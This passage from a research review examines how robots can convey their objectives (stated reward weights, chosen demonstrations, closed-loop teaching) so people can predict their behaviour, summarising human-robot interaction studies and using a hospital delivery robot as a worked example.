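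Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, found a similar preference for explanations that give facts. They described to 33 people household tasks in a kitchen in which a robot did something surprising. For example, a robot that should put dirty cups in the dishwasher first goes to the dishwasher without them, because it can't open the door with its hands full. On a usefulness scale from 1 to 5, participants rated explanations that only named the action 1.53 on average, and those that only named the overall goal 1.59. Explanations with the key facts behind the action averaged 4.38, and longer lists of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88.

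The low score for goals is weak evidence against communicating objectives, because the participants already knew the task from the description. In Persiani and Hellström's terms, a goal that the listener already knows has no information gain. The bare goal also left out any trade-offs, the part of an objective that people are least likely to know. Finally, the participants rated how useful an explanation seemed after a surprise, which may be a poor guide to how well it would help them predict the next surprise.

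### Objectives and plans without a direct comparison

In one experiment with a physical robot, researchers did tell some participants something close to its objective. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, had 60 people play the video game Snake while a small robot crossed three large maps. The players had to press a button if the robot entered a certain type of square, such as a comet. Half of them were also told that the robot "is programmed to avoid the comets", which amounts to naming one feature with a negative weight of unknown size.

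This sentence had no overall effect on how much people trusted the robot or how predictable they found it. On the first two maps, the players who heard it seemed to play Snake more actively and lose less often, which suggests they felt less need to watch the robot. This difference was gone by the third map. The sentence may also have affected how people judged mistakes. Players who heard it rated the robot as malfunctioning more when it entered a forbidden square than when it didn't, while the other group's ratings showed no clear difference.

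However, the experiment was not a good test of prediction. Both groups knew which squares mattered, because they had to press the button for them. The robot also followed a fixed path, which led through a forbidden square on two of the three maps, so anyone who relied on the stated aim would have predicted wrongly there.

No published study seems to have compared a stated objective with an announced plan by testing people's predictions in new situations, though several come close. Huang and colleagues tested whether people could anticipate a car's behaviour in new situations, but they compared different ways of choosing examples of its driving. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) had a robot explain its trade-offs by describing a route it had rejected, such as one that was five minutes shorter but had 0.4 more expected collisions.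 This helped people judge whether the robot's plan was the best one for a given set of preferences, but participants judged a finished plan rather than predicting a new one.

Two studies of software agents used charts that split an agent's expected reward into its parts. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the charts helped people identify the agent's preferences in a driving simulation and the game Pacman. Selected scenes of the agent's behaviour helped only in Pacman. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people who saw such charts scored higher on a test of how well they understood the agent. Neither study compared the charts with an announced plan.

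An experiment with the hospital robot could compare announcing actions with explaining aims directly. One group of nurses could hear "I will take A" or "I will take B" before each of several trips, while another group learns how the robot weighs seconds against people. Both groups would then predict its choices when the number of people in the corridors changes and after a new corridor opens. The researchers would have to choose the announced trips carefully, because nurses can infer much of the objective from a few revealing choices.

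## Ways of conveying an objective: statements, weights and chosen examples

The nurses in such an experiment would first have to learn the robot's objective before they could use it to predict what the robot will do. The quickest way to teach it is to state it: "The robot will spend up to five extra seconds for each person it avoids." Another way is to show the nurses a few well-chosen trips and let them work out the trade-off. Researchers have tried both, and how well each works depends on the objective and the learner.

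### Stating the objective

Direct statements differ in how much of the objective they convey. The sentence about five seconds gives the nurses the exact value of w. If they instead hear a ranking of features, such as "one person matters more than one second", they learn only that w is above 1. With three people in corridor A, a robot with w = 2 takes A and a robot with w = 8 takes B, though both values fit the ranking. The nurses can predict the robot's choice from this ranking only when there are at least 20 people in corridor A. A looser summary, such as "the robot tries to keep out of people's way", leaves out time, so the nurses might expect the robot to take corridor B whenever anyone is in A.

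Exact statements become harder to use as the number of features grows. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed an experiment to find out which kinds of explanation work best. They focused mainly on robots that learn their objectives from people, because a person can teach such a robot faster after seeing what it has misunderstood. They distinguished explanations that describe the features and their weights from explanations that describe the resulting behaviour, and suggested tests to measure how well people understand a reward function.

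*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a broad range of explanations for reward functions with different numbers of features. When the reward had more features, people understood it less well and had a higher workload. Giving them the reward information directly was effective whether there were few features or many, but full or nearly full information also came with a higher workload.

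The next most effective approach was to give people an abstraction, a coarser version of the reward. For example, a car could give a single weight for ride smoothness instead of separate weights for acceleration, braking and turning. When there were many features, abstractions were associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants. But abstractions leave out detail, so a passenger who knows only the smoothness weight can't predict whether the car will brake hard or swerve.

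Sanneman and Tucker (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff*, studied how simplifying a reward affects people's understanding and workload. They generated abstractions that varied in complexity and in distortion, meaning how far the simplified reward departs from the real one. They tested understanding by asking people to rank the features and identify the best demonstration, and measured workload with NASA's TLX, a standard questionnaire. Workload rose with the complexity of the abstraction.

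The choice of test matters because a person can know the weights without knowing what behaviour they produce. A nurse could repeat "five seconds per person" correctly and still send a trolley down the wrong corridor. In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) analysed people's scores on four measures of agreement with an agent's reward function and found two underlying components. One reflects how closely a person's features and weights match the agent's, and the other how closely their policies match. The thesis also reports experiments in which people had several tasks to do at once or dealt with several agents. Abstractions were again a promising compromise between giving complete information and limiting workload, but they had to suit the domain, the context and the user.

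Numbers about a single decision may not be enough either. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 participants saw the reward charts mentioned earlier, maps of what the agent was paying attention to, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

### Finding the right words

A robot can also convey reward information in ordinary sentences, but it must then decide how precise to be. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) uses the example of a burning building. A visitor who hears "There's a fire near Conference Room 3" may not know where that room is. "The north half of the building is on fire" is less accurate, but the visitor can act on it.

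SPEAR starts with an estimate of the listener's reward function. It simulates what the listener would do and finds the places where a wrong belief about rewards would lead them astray. It then searches a list of phrases, such as "the central hallway", each of which covers certain places and has a penalty, which could be its length. SPEAR picks the set of phrases with the lowest total penalty that covers all the dangerous places the listener needs to hear about. It adds a large penalty if the phrases also cover the route the listener should take.

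Tabrez and colleagues designed this to change what the listener does, but a robot could describe its own objective in the same way. However, the program tailors the message to one journey, so the same message can mislead the listener on another. In one of their illustrations, the message that the centre hallway is on fire leads the listener to believe in some fires that don't exist. This does no harm to someone whose best route avoids the hallway anyway, but someone starting from another room might avoid a safe stretch of it. The hospital robot would have the same problem with "I avoid corridor A when there are visitors", which is short and correct for six visitors but wrong for two.

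Tabrez and colleagues also assume that the listener understands the phrases, plans rationally, and is wrong only about the rewards, not about what actions do.

### Why show examples at all?

Lee and colleagues' 2022 paper gives two reasons for having people infer a robot's objective from examples instead of just stating it. People may struggle to work out the best behaviour from a set of numbers, especially when there are many features, and some features, such as how aggressively a car drives, are hard to define. They also cite evidence from Sukkerd and colleagues that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany the numerical reward. This supports using both, and it fits with Sanneman and Shah's finding that complete information is effective but tiring. Demonstrations may also be easier for people to follow than descriptions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026),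 a study of people teaching a robot, workload tended to be lower when the robot performed its current idea of the task than when it described what it didn't understand.

People already learn from examples whenever they spend time with a robot. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, calls this passive familiarisation and points out that it can be slow, because informative situations come up by chance, and dangerous, because people rely on a poor understanding of the robot until then. Engineers may be able to list what a robot will do in every situation in a factory, but nobody can do this for city traffic or a crowded hotel lobby. Huang instead proposes a short training phase in which the robot shows people the situations they can learn the most from.

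### Choosing examples for a simulated learner

To find these situations, Huang and colleagues simulate a learner and search for the examples that would teach it best. The hospital robot can illustrate the steps. Suppose a nurse thinks that w might be 1, 3, 5 or 8, and gives each value a probability of one quarter. These probabilities are the nurse's prior. After each example, Bayes' rule updates them:

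P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × P(example 2 | θ) × …

Here θ stands for a possible objective, and P(example | θ) is how likely the learner thinks the robot's behaviour would be if θ were its objective. An exact learner sets this to 1 if the behaviour is the best possible for θ, and to 0 if it isn't. Each example therefore either rules out a value of w completely or leaves it in the running. The robot's real value is 5, so a single trip would have the following effect:

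| People in corridor A | Robot's choice | Values of w still possible | Probability of w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1, 3, 5, 8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | A | 1, 3, 5 | 1/3 |
| 5 | B | 5, 8 | 1/2 |
| 6 | B | 5, 8 | 1/2 |
| 7 | B | 3, 5, 8 | 1/3 |

The program chooses examples greedily. It first picks the one that most raises the probability of the true objective, then the best one to add, and so on. Here it would first show a trip with five or six people in the corridor, then the trip with three, which rules out w = 8 and ends the lesson. A greedy search can miss the best combination, but Huang and colleagues show that it comes close for learners who start with equal probabilities and only rule objectives in or out. For such learners, an example eliminates the same objectives whenever they see it, so showing it later has no advantage.

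Real nurses are unlikely to be exact learners. Suppose the robot takes B when there are six people in A. To rule out w = 3, a nurse would have to notice that A would then cost 58 and B 60, so the robot would have taken A. With such a small difference, she may well still think 3 is possible. With five people in A, the costs are 55 and 60, so 3 is easier to rule out. Suppose the simulated learner keeps any value of w for which the robot's choice is within three seconds of the best one. The trip with six people then leaves 3, 5 and 8, while the trip with five leaves only 5 and 8. A program that allows for approximate learning would choose the trip with five people, while one that assumes exact learning would rate the two trips equally.

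Huang and colleagues considered two kinds of approximate learner. The first, as in this example, eliminates an objective only if the robot's path is more than a cut-off distance from the best path for that objective. The second keeps every objective but multiplies the probability of each by e^(−λd), where d is the distance between the two paths and λ sets how quickly the probability falls.

They also tried three definitions of distance. The first compares the rewards of the two paths, as with the three seconds above. The second measures the average physical distance between the paths. The third treats all paths with the same strategy as identical, so merging just ahead of another car counts as the same behaviour as merging well ahead. Distances under the third definition are either zero or infinite, so the cut-off makes no difference to it. This left five approximate learners.

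The researchers set the cut-off and λ for these learners so that the program would choose as many different examples as possible, up to ten, because they assumed people benefit from seeing several. They did not fit the learners to data from people.

### What people learned about a simulated car

For their experiments, Huang and colleagues created 21,216 highway scenes, each with three lanes, the self-driving car and one other car. The scenes fell into four types. In merging scenes, the self-driving car could go ahead of the other car or behind it. In braking scenes, it could stay behind a car in its lane or pass it. In tailgating scenes, it could change lanes or speed up. In the remaining scenes, the other car made no difference.

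The program for an exact learner chose only one example. Every other objective under consideration would have produced at least a slightly different path in that scene, so an exact learner could rule them all out. People can't see such small differences, let alone calculate the path each objective would produce.

The main study had 191 participants, recruited online and divided among the exact version and the five approximate ones. Of these, 161 passed an attention check and were included in the analysis. Each participant watched the chosen examples and then saw six new scenes, each with four possible paths for the car. For each scene, they picked the path that best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for a scene was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong.

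Most of the approximate versions did not do much better than the exact one. The best of them used physical distance and a cut-off, and its participants scored significantly higher than those in the exact group (p = 0.025). The number of examples had almost no correlation with the scores (r = 0.03), so showing more of them was not in itself an advantage. The evidence for the approximate learner is weaker than the p-value suggests, because Huang and colleagues picked the best of five versions and then tested it on the same data.

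Random examples were a harder comparison. Another 33 people, 28 of whom passed the attention check, watched the car in eight random scenes. The researchers generated 1,000 random sequences and used one of average informativeness, to avoid an unusually lucky or unlucky selection. Participants who saw the best version's examples scored higher than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The exact version's single example seemed worse than the random ones.

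People scored well on a strategy if they had seen an example of it. Those who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than those who had seen neither. People who had only watched the car merge ahead of others tended to think it always did. Huang and colleagues turned this into a measure that counts the examples of the tested strategy or, if there were none, subtracts the examples of its opposite. The measure correlated strongly with the scores (r = 0.83).

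Each extra example either narrows down the objective for the simulated learners or does nothing, but even an accurate example could mislead people. For instance, nurses who only ever see the hospital robot take corridor B to get around a crowd might conclude that it always avoids people.

The researchers then added a rule that the examples must cover every strategy, and tested it on 63 new participants, of whom they kept 53. The group taught by the best version scored significantly higher than the original random group (p = 0.049). The group taught with random examples that covered every strategy did not score significantly higher (p = 0.159), which suggests that the simulated learner also helped. But 0.049 is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for testing several hypotheses.

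The result also doesn't show whether participants could predict the car's behaviour in an unfamiliar kind of situation, such as a roundabout. The test scenes put the other car in different places and at different speeds, but after the change, participants had already seen an example of every strategy in the test. They may have learned the car's trade-offs, or just what it does in each type of scene.

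### Examples that contradict expectations

In Huang and colleagues' method, the program starts with a fixed sample of possible objectives and only changes their probabilities. Lee and colleagues wanted the program to account more for what the learner expects at each point in the lesson. An example is most useful when it differs from what the learner would have predicted.

The standard method of inverse reinforcement learning compares the robot's route with routes that take one different action and then continue optimally. These routes are easy to compute, but some make no sense to people. In the delivery task with patches of mud, one of them avoids the mud at first and goes through it later. No set of weights would produce such a route, so a person is unlikely to expect it. A person who has just seen the robot walk around one patch is more likely to expect it to walk around two.

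The program therefore tracks the weights a learner could still believe in and samples from them. For each sampled set of weights, it works out the route a learner with that belief would expect. It compares these routes with what the robot would actually do in every available situation, and shows the example that would narrow down the learner's beliefs the most. Then it updates its estimate of the learner's beliefs and repeats the process.

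Lee and colleagues combined this with a second idea from teaching, introducing features in stages. In the delivery task, the first examples might involve only mud and the number of steps. The next would involve the battery charger and the number of steps. The learner would then see examples that combine all three.

They tested both ideas on 216 people with three robots: the delivery robot, one that crossed different kinds of tiles, and one that could pick up a skateboard to travel more easily. Abstract shapes and colours stood for things like mud, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about such things. The researchers told participants which features mattered, but not how much weight each one had. After seeing five to seven examples, participants had to draw the robot's best route in six new situations.

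The program could also predict how hard each situation would be by estimating how many of the learner's possible beliefs would lead to the right answer. Participants did worse in the situations it predicted would be harder, finding the best route in 86% of the easy situations, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

The teaching methods themselves made less difference. The table shows how often each group found the best route:

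| Examples chosen to contradict | Features in stages | Easy | Hard | All situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-action departures | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One-action departures | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| The learner's expectations | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| The learner's expectations | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Lee and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the two ways of choosing examples. Examples that contradicted the learner's expectations helped in hard situations (44% compared with 37%, averaged over the groups with and without stages) but hurt in easy ones (83% compared with 90%). The table shows that the harm was limited to the group that saw all the features at once. The group that saw them in stages did as well in easy situations as any other group. The first surprising examples may have been too much to take in. However, the group given both stages and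 surprising examples reported the most mental effort.

All four sets of examples narrowed down the possible weights to the same extent, so an ideal learner would have done equally well with any of them. People did better with some sets than others, which shows how much the order and presentation of examples can matter. Users most need to know the robot's exact trade-offs in hard situations, yet even the best group got more than half of these wrong, with only three features to learn.

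Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein put the idea of surprise into a formula in a short paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume that Alon, Barnby and colleagues edited. They score an action a in a state s as

P(a | s, true reward) ÷ average of P(a | s, believed reward)

where the average is over a sample of rewards that the user might currently believe in. The score is high when the robot is likely to take the action but the user wouldn't expect it. If the nurse still thinks that w could be 1, 3, 5 or 8, all four values predict that the robot will take corridor A when it is empty, so this trip scores about 1. Only two of them predict corridor B when there are five people in A, so that trip scores about 2.

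Their program plans the whole demonstration, with each step's score as its reward, so it can look for a route that is informative as a whole even if the first steps aren't. It also doesn't need the true reward to be on a fixed list of candidates, a requirement they describe as a limitation of Huang and colleagues' method. In a simulated grid with three goals of different value, a learner taught this way inferred the rewards more accurately than one taught with baseline methods. Given the mixed results with human learners, success with a simulated one is only a first step, and they leave tests with people to future work.

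### Testing the learner along the way

In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) had their program act more like a human teacher, checking what people had understood during the lesson and responding to their mistakes instead of showing a fixed series of examples.

This required a model of the learner that allows for imperfect learning. A program that assumes exact learning permanently rules out a belief as soon as an example contradicts it, so it cannot account for a person who has seen the example but still gets the corresponding test question wrong. Lee and colleagues instead used a particle filter, which represents the learner's beliefs as a cloud of points, each standing for one set of weights. Each example or test answer divides the possible weights into those that are consistent with it and those that aren't, as with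 the half-spaces described earlier. Points on the consistent side all count equally. Points on the other side count for less the further they are from the boundary, but they aren't removed at once. The program regularly replaces unlikely points with new ones near the likely ones, and it starts a new cloud if an answer conflicts strongly with the whole current one.

A lesson about mud might begin with one example in which the robot goes around the mud and another in which it goes through. The learner then predicts the robot's route in a new situation. If the answer is right, the program moves on to the next lesson. If it is wrong, the program shows the correct route, gives a simpler example of the point the learner missed, and tests the learner again. If the learner fails that test too, the program keeps testing and correcting until the learner succeeds.

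The researchers analysed 204 of the study's 206 participants, in three equal groups. The first group saw only examples, chosen with the 2022 method. The second also took tests and saw the correct answers, and the third had the full programme with extra examples and tests. The median total number of examples and tests was the same in each group, so the third group did not simply get more teaching.

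Afterwards, all the participants predicted routes for the delivery robot and the skateboard robot in new situations. Lee and colleagues measured their regret, the difference in reward between the best route and the one the participant drew. In the hospital example, a nurse who predicts corridor A when six people are there has a regret of 10, because the penalty is 70 for A and 60 for B. Regret is smaller for a near miss than for a serious error, a difference that a count of right answers would not show.

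| Teaching method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.42 |
| Examples, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Full programme | 0.24 |

The full programme reduced regret by 43% compared with examples alone (p = 0.027), the clearest benefit of any of these example-based methods in unseen situations. Most of the reduction came from the harder skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The group with tests and corrections but no extra examples did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so it is unclear how much the extra examples contributed.

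The participants didn't seem to notice the difference, and the three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot. In the skateboard task, people found the lessons with tests and corrections less usable than examples alone (2.64 compared with 3.21 out of 5). Several wanted more examples to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning you are wrong without further help is frustrating.

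The new situations again had the same features and actions in a different layout. Like those before it, the study also assumed that the learner knew everything about the robot's world except the weights, which is easier to arrange in a small grid than in a hospital.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried to improve the tests, using the delivery and skateboard robots and a fixed set of lessons from this line of research. Studies in schools have found that pupils remember more if they explain their reasoning, or if they find and correct mistakes in someone else's work. One group of participants therefore had to explain each prediction. A second group saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and drew the right route. These wrong routes were common mistakes from an earlier study, such as cutting through mud when the robot would go around it. A third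 group took ordinary tests.

Narayan tested 39 people immediately after the lessons, and 30 of them again about a day later. The three groups did not differ significantly on either test, or in how much their scores changed between the two. On average, the groups that explained or corrected routes gave slightly more right answers the second time, while the ordinary group gave slightly fewer. Narayan describes this in the abstract as better retention, but with only 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, the difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants gave such brief or nonsensical explanations that they can't have learned much from the exercise.

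The learner can also ask for examples. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Qian and Unhelkar in which people could request particular demonstrations from an agent. People learned the most and rated the experience highest when the program chose some examples and they chose others. A nurse who has just heard that the robot will spend five extra seconds per person could ask to see what it does with three people in corridor A, and check at once whether she has understood.

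## What the user must know and work out

A nurse who wants to know what the robot does with three people in corridor A can also work out the answer herself. She adds five seconds for each person to A's 40 seconds, gets 55, and predicts A because B takes 60. The sum is easy, but the prediction relies on five assumptions about the nurse:

| The nurse must | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| recognise the features | she counts three people and predicts A, but the robot also counts two patients asleep on trolleys and takes B |
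| share the robot's domain model | she predicts B when there are six people in A, not knowing that building work has slowed B to 80 seconds |
| believe that the robot optimises well | she works out that A is better, but doesn't trust the robot to choose it |
| plan far enough ahead | she expects the robot to visit the nearest ward first, but another order is shorter overall |
| reason from the robot's aims | she expects B because the robot took B yesterday, when A was busier |

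Even a simple-sounding feature like "people" needs a definition. The nurse has to know whether a porter pushing a wheelchair counts as one person or two, and whether someone standing in a doorway counts at all. When two options score almost the same, one such case can change the prediction.

### Trusting the robot to choose well

The user's belief about how well the robot optimises can be written as a number. Suppose the nurse thinks that the robot chooses between corridors with costs C_A and C_B according to

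P(A) = e^(−βC_A) ÷ (e^(−βC_A) + e^(−βC_B))

where β is her confidence that the robot picks the cheaper one. With two people in A, the costs are 50 and 60. If β is 1, she is almost certain that the robot will take A. If β is 0.1, she gives A a probability of only 73%, and if β is 0, she might as well toss a coin. She knows the objective equally well in all three cases.

Too much confidence in the robot's choices also causes errors. A robot that has to decide quickly may settle for the best route it has found so far. If it takes B by mistake when there are two people in A, a nurse who expects perfect choices will conclude that w is at least 10. She will then predict the wrong route on days when the robot chooses correctly.

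### Inferring aims or copying behaviour

The methods for choosing examples mostly assume that people work out the robot's objective and then plan as the robot would. People could instead recall the most similar situation they have seen and expect the same action again, without thinking about the objective. Researchers call this imitation learning when a program does it.

Lage and colleagues tested which of these things people do, with 147 participants and two tasks. In one, an agent moved around a grid of 81 coloured tiles, and each colour had its own reward. In the other, an agent treated a simulated HIV patient. Six bars showed the patient's blood measurements, and the agent could give either of two drugs, both or neither. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that participants couldn't use medical knowledge.

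Each participant saw a page of examples for one task, predicted nine actions in new situations, and described how they made their predictions. Some participants saw examples with several steps in a row, which a program had chosen for a learner who infers rewards. Others saw single steps that a program had chosen for a learner who imitates.

| | Coloured grid | HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who described imitation | 15% | 78% |
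| Participants who described inferring rewards | 27% | One person |
| Correct predictions with examples for imitators | 38% | 45% |
| Correct predictions with examples for reward learners | 37% | 33% |
| Correct predictions by random guessing | 20% | 25% |

In the HIV task, where most people imitated, the examples chosen for imitators led to significantly better predictions. On the grid, the choice of examples made no significant difference, even among the participants who reasoned from rewards. But scores there were strongly related to how people reasoned. The 20 people who described inferring rewards predicted 66% of the grid actions correctly, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation.

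These figures depend on what people wrote about their own thinking, and most descriptions of the grid task were too vague to classify. The people who reasoned from rewards may also have been more careful in general.

An objective is useless to someone who doesn't know what the actions do, which would explain the difference between the tasks. Anyone can see that moving left on a grid leads to the tile on the left, but few people can predict what an unnamed drug will do to six unnamed measurements, so they have little choice but to compare charts. Lage and colleagues picked the HIV task partly because they expected this, and they suggest that people imitate more in unfamiliar domains. The layout may also have contributed, since participants saw the whole grid at once but only separate charts for the patient.

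Some participants also failed to recognise the features. The researchers had told them that the agent on the grid responded only to the colours of the tiles, yet one wrote that it seemed to be "trying to get to the center of the screen". In the HIV task, some people compared the heights of the bars and others the overall shape of the chart. This may help explain why people did much worse than the programs, which were right at least 67% of the time on the same questions when given the examples intended for them.

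Narayan found more reasoning from rewards. The results supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses about the teaching methods, including those about how helpful the exercises would seem and how taxing people would find the lessons. But the two groups that had to explain their answers produced 363 explanations, which two people sorted into types. Narayan then classified each of the 25 learners by the type they used most:

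| Main type of explanation | Learners |
|---|---|
| Rewards, costs and trade-offs | 15 |
| The task or its instructions | 4 |
| How confident or confused they felt | 3 |
| Earlier examples | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

One learner in the first group argued that a detour to a green tile was too long to be worth it. Another described "testing my theory of green's value". An imitator wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously."

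The 15 learners who reasoned mainly from rewards generally predicted the robots' routes best, both straight after the lessons and a day later. Only the single learner in the "other" category did better, and only on some measures. These comparisons are weak because each of the remaining categories had only one to four people. They also can't show that reasoning from rewards caused the better predictions, because, as Narayan points out, people who naturally think this way may be better at the task.

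The lessons probably also encouraged this kind of reasoning, because they taught one trade-off at a time, whereas Lage and colleagues' participants had to make sense of a single page.

Copying works well when the new situation resembles an old one in the ways that matter. An imitator who saw the robot take B yesterday because A was crowded will predict B again today, even if B is now crowded enough to make A the better choice.

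A nurse who knows the robot's objective but has never seen the robot has no past trips on which to base a prediction. After a few weeks on the ward she will have seen many, and she may find it easier to remember them than to calculate what the robot will do from its objective.

### How far ahead people plan

Choosing between two corridors takes one comparison, but most robots have to make several choices in a row, and the best first choice can depend on later ones. Suppose the hospital robot has to visit three wards along one empty corridor. The maternity ward is 10 metres to its right, surgery is 12 metres to its left and the children's ward is 40 metres to its right. The robot's objective is to travel as little as possible.

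A nurse who thinks one step ahead predicts that the robot will go to the maternity ward, which is nearest. If she thinks two steps ahead, she predicts the same, because visiting maternity and then surgery takes 32 metres, while the reverse order takes 34. But the robot would then have to come back for the children's ward, for a total of 84 metres, whereas the whole round is 64 metres if it goes to surgery first. The nurse has to think three steps ahead to see why the robot turns left.

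Newcomers to a task often don't look that far ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. In one experiment, 302 people played some of the games for the first time. A computer model that searched one step ahead matched their moves better than either a model that searched about five steps ahead or one that moved at random.

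Another 314 people watched recordings of these games and predicted the next move. The one-step model also matched their predictions best. The deeper model often favoured strong moves that seem counter-intuitive to novices. The participants were predicting the moves of other beginners, so they might have thought harder about a machine they knew to be a good planner. But the result suggests that a robot's best first step may look like a mistake to a new user.

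People seem to plan further ahead in tasks they have practised. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a board of 36 squares. The game has about 12 million billion possible positions, too many for anyone to consider. The researchers fitted a computer model to people's moves and estimated that players planned about four to six moves ahead, including the opponent's.

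This estimate may be too high. The players reported planning less far, and in the model the later moves of a plan are much vaguer than the first few. The model also often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, and the estimate falls if the search stops earlier. The effect of practice is more reliable. Over five sessions, 30 participants planned further ahead and overlooked fewer important patterns on the board. Better attention improved their play at least as much as deeper planning did.

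Nurses often have to predict a robot's route in a few seconds. In another of van Opheusden and colleagues' experiments, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they planned further ahead but didn't play better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

A puzzle without an opponent is closer to the robot's delivery round. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people 90 puzzles on a phone. They had 60 seconds to draw a path through all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, where people had to plan up to eight gems ahead.

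The researchers compared people's first attempts with eight versions of a planning program, each looking a different number of gems ahead. The best match was usually the version that looked just far enough to solve the puzzle, so people seem to adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. They still solved fewer of the puzzles that required deeper planning. The analysis covered only the 65 people, out of 160, who had attempted at least 80 puzzles, and they may have been unusually keen.

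People save effort in other ways too. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, note that people tend to consider only a few options when they plan. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* adds that they may reuse strategies they have learned. For example, a nurse could learn that on a straight corridor, the robot visits the shorter side first. This rule gives the right answer for the three wards without searching, though it would fail if the corridor were full of people.

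### Leaving things out

People also simplify the task itself. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a reduced version of a task, which includes only the details worth thinking about. They give each reduced version a value:

value = how well the resulting plan works in the full task − number of details included

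In the experiments, people had to find short routes through mazes. The details they could consider were obstacles, and each step lost them one point. An obstacle is therefore worth considering only if doing so saves more than one step. This is true of an obstacle that blocks a tempting shortcut, but usually not of one in a far corner.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported being more aware of obstacles that scored higher under the formula. The formula also predicted which obstacles people remembered in mazes where some important ones lay far from the best route, so people weren't just remembering what they had passed.

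The participants were planning their own routes, but a nurse who predicts a robot's route probably simplifies in a similar way. She may know that visitors gather in corridor A at two o'clock but not think of it while she works out the robot's afternoon round. Her prediction then fails as if she had never known, although a reminder would be enough to correct it.

### Deriving a plan and checking one

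A robot can spare people most of this work by announcing its plan. If it says it will visit surgery, maternity and then the children's ward, the nurse can quickly confirm that the plan covers all three. She can also add up the distances and see that the route is 64 metres long, shorter than the 84 metres of the order she expected. Similarly, in the gem puzzles, finding a path may require planning eight gems ahead, but anyone can trace a finished path with a finger and see that it reaches every gem.

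Checking that a plan is the best one is harder. Three wards can be visited in six orders, so the nurse still has four to rule out. With ten wards there are 3,628,800 orders. Without a shortcut, proving that none of them is better can take as much work as finding the best one. Most users don't need such a proof, though. They want to know where the robot is going, and perhaps why it isn't taking the route they had in mind.

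Following a plan also gives people less insight into the reasons for it than making it does. Ho and colleagues had 80 people follow an earlier participant's exact path through a maze by collecting "breadcrumbs", so they made the same moves without having to plan them. Their memory of the obstacles, even combined with results from people who had only looked at the mazes, could not fully account for what the original planners remembered. A nurse who always follows the robot's announcements may likewise never notice the obstacles that explain its route, and be no better prepared when those obstacles move.

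### Predictability without reproducing the optimiser

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the usual definition of predictable motion, which is the path to a known goal that minimises the robot's cost function. People would expect exactly that path only if they shared the robot's cost function and could work out which path minimises it.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, object that this is too restrictive. People's expectations rarely take the form of a cost function, and an observer "need not mentally reproduce the robot's optimizer" to find its movements predictable. A nurse who has worked beside the robot for a year may never be surprised by it, even if she can't name any feature of its objective.

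They propose measuring people's expectations directly. Their score for a path of N steps is

predictability = (1/N) × log P(path | goal, situation)

where P is the probability that people would expect this path. Dividing by N gives the average per step, so that long paths don't score worse just for being long. The researchers would estimate P from demonstrations, by asking people which movement they would choose or approve for the robot in that situation.

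Suppose ten new nurses, who don't know w, each show which corridor the robot should take when there are three people in A. Two choose A and eight choose B. If we treat the choice of corridor as a single step and use natural logarithms, A scores log 0.2, or about −1.6, and B scores log 0.8, or about −0.2. The robot's choice, A, is therefore less predictable than B, although it is optimal for w = 5.

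Demonstrations can be expensive, and people may be unable to show a movement that suits the robot's body. Pagliarani and colleagues would therefore also learn from occasions when people step in to stop or correct the robot. They multiply the probability of each path by the probability that people let it continue, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If the nurses let the robot continue on 90% of its trips through A but only 50% of those through B, the calculation is

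A: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which becomes 0.31

B: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, which becomes 0.69

B is still more predictable, but by less than before.

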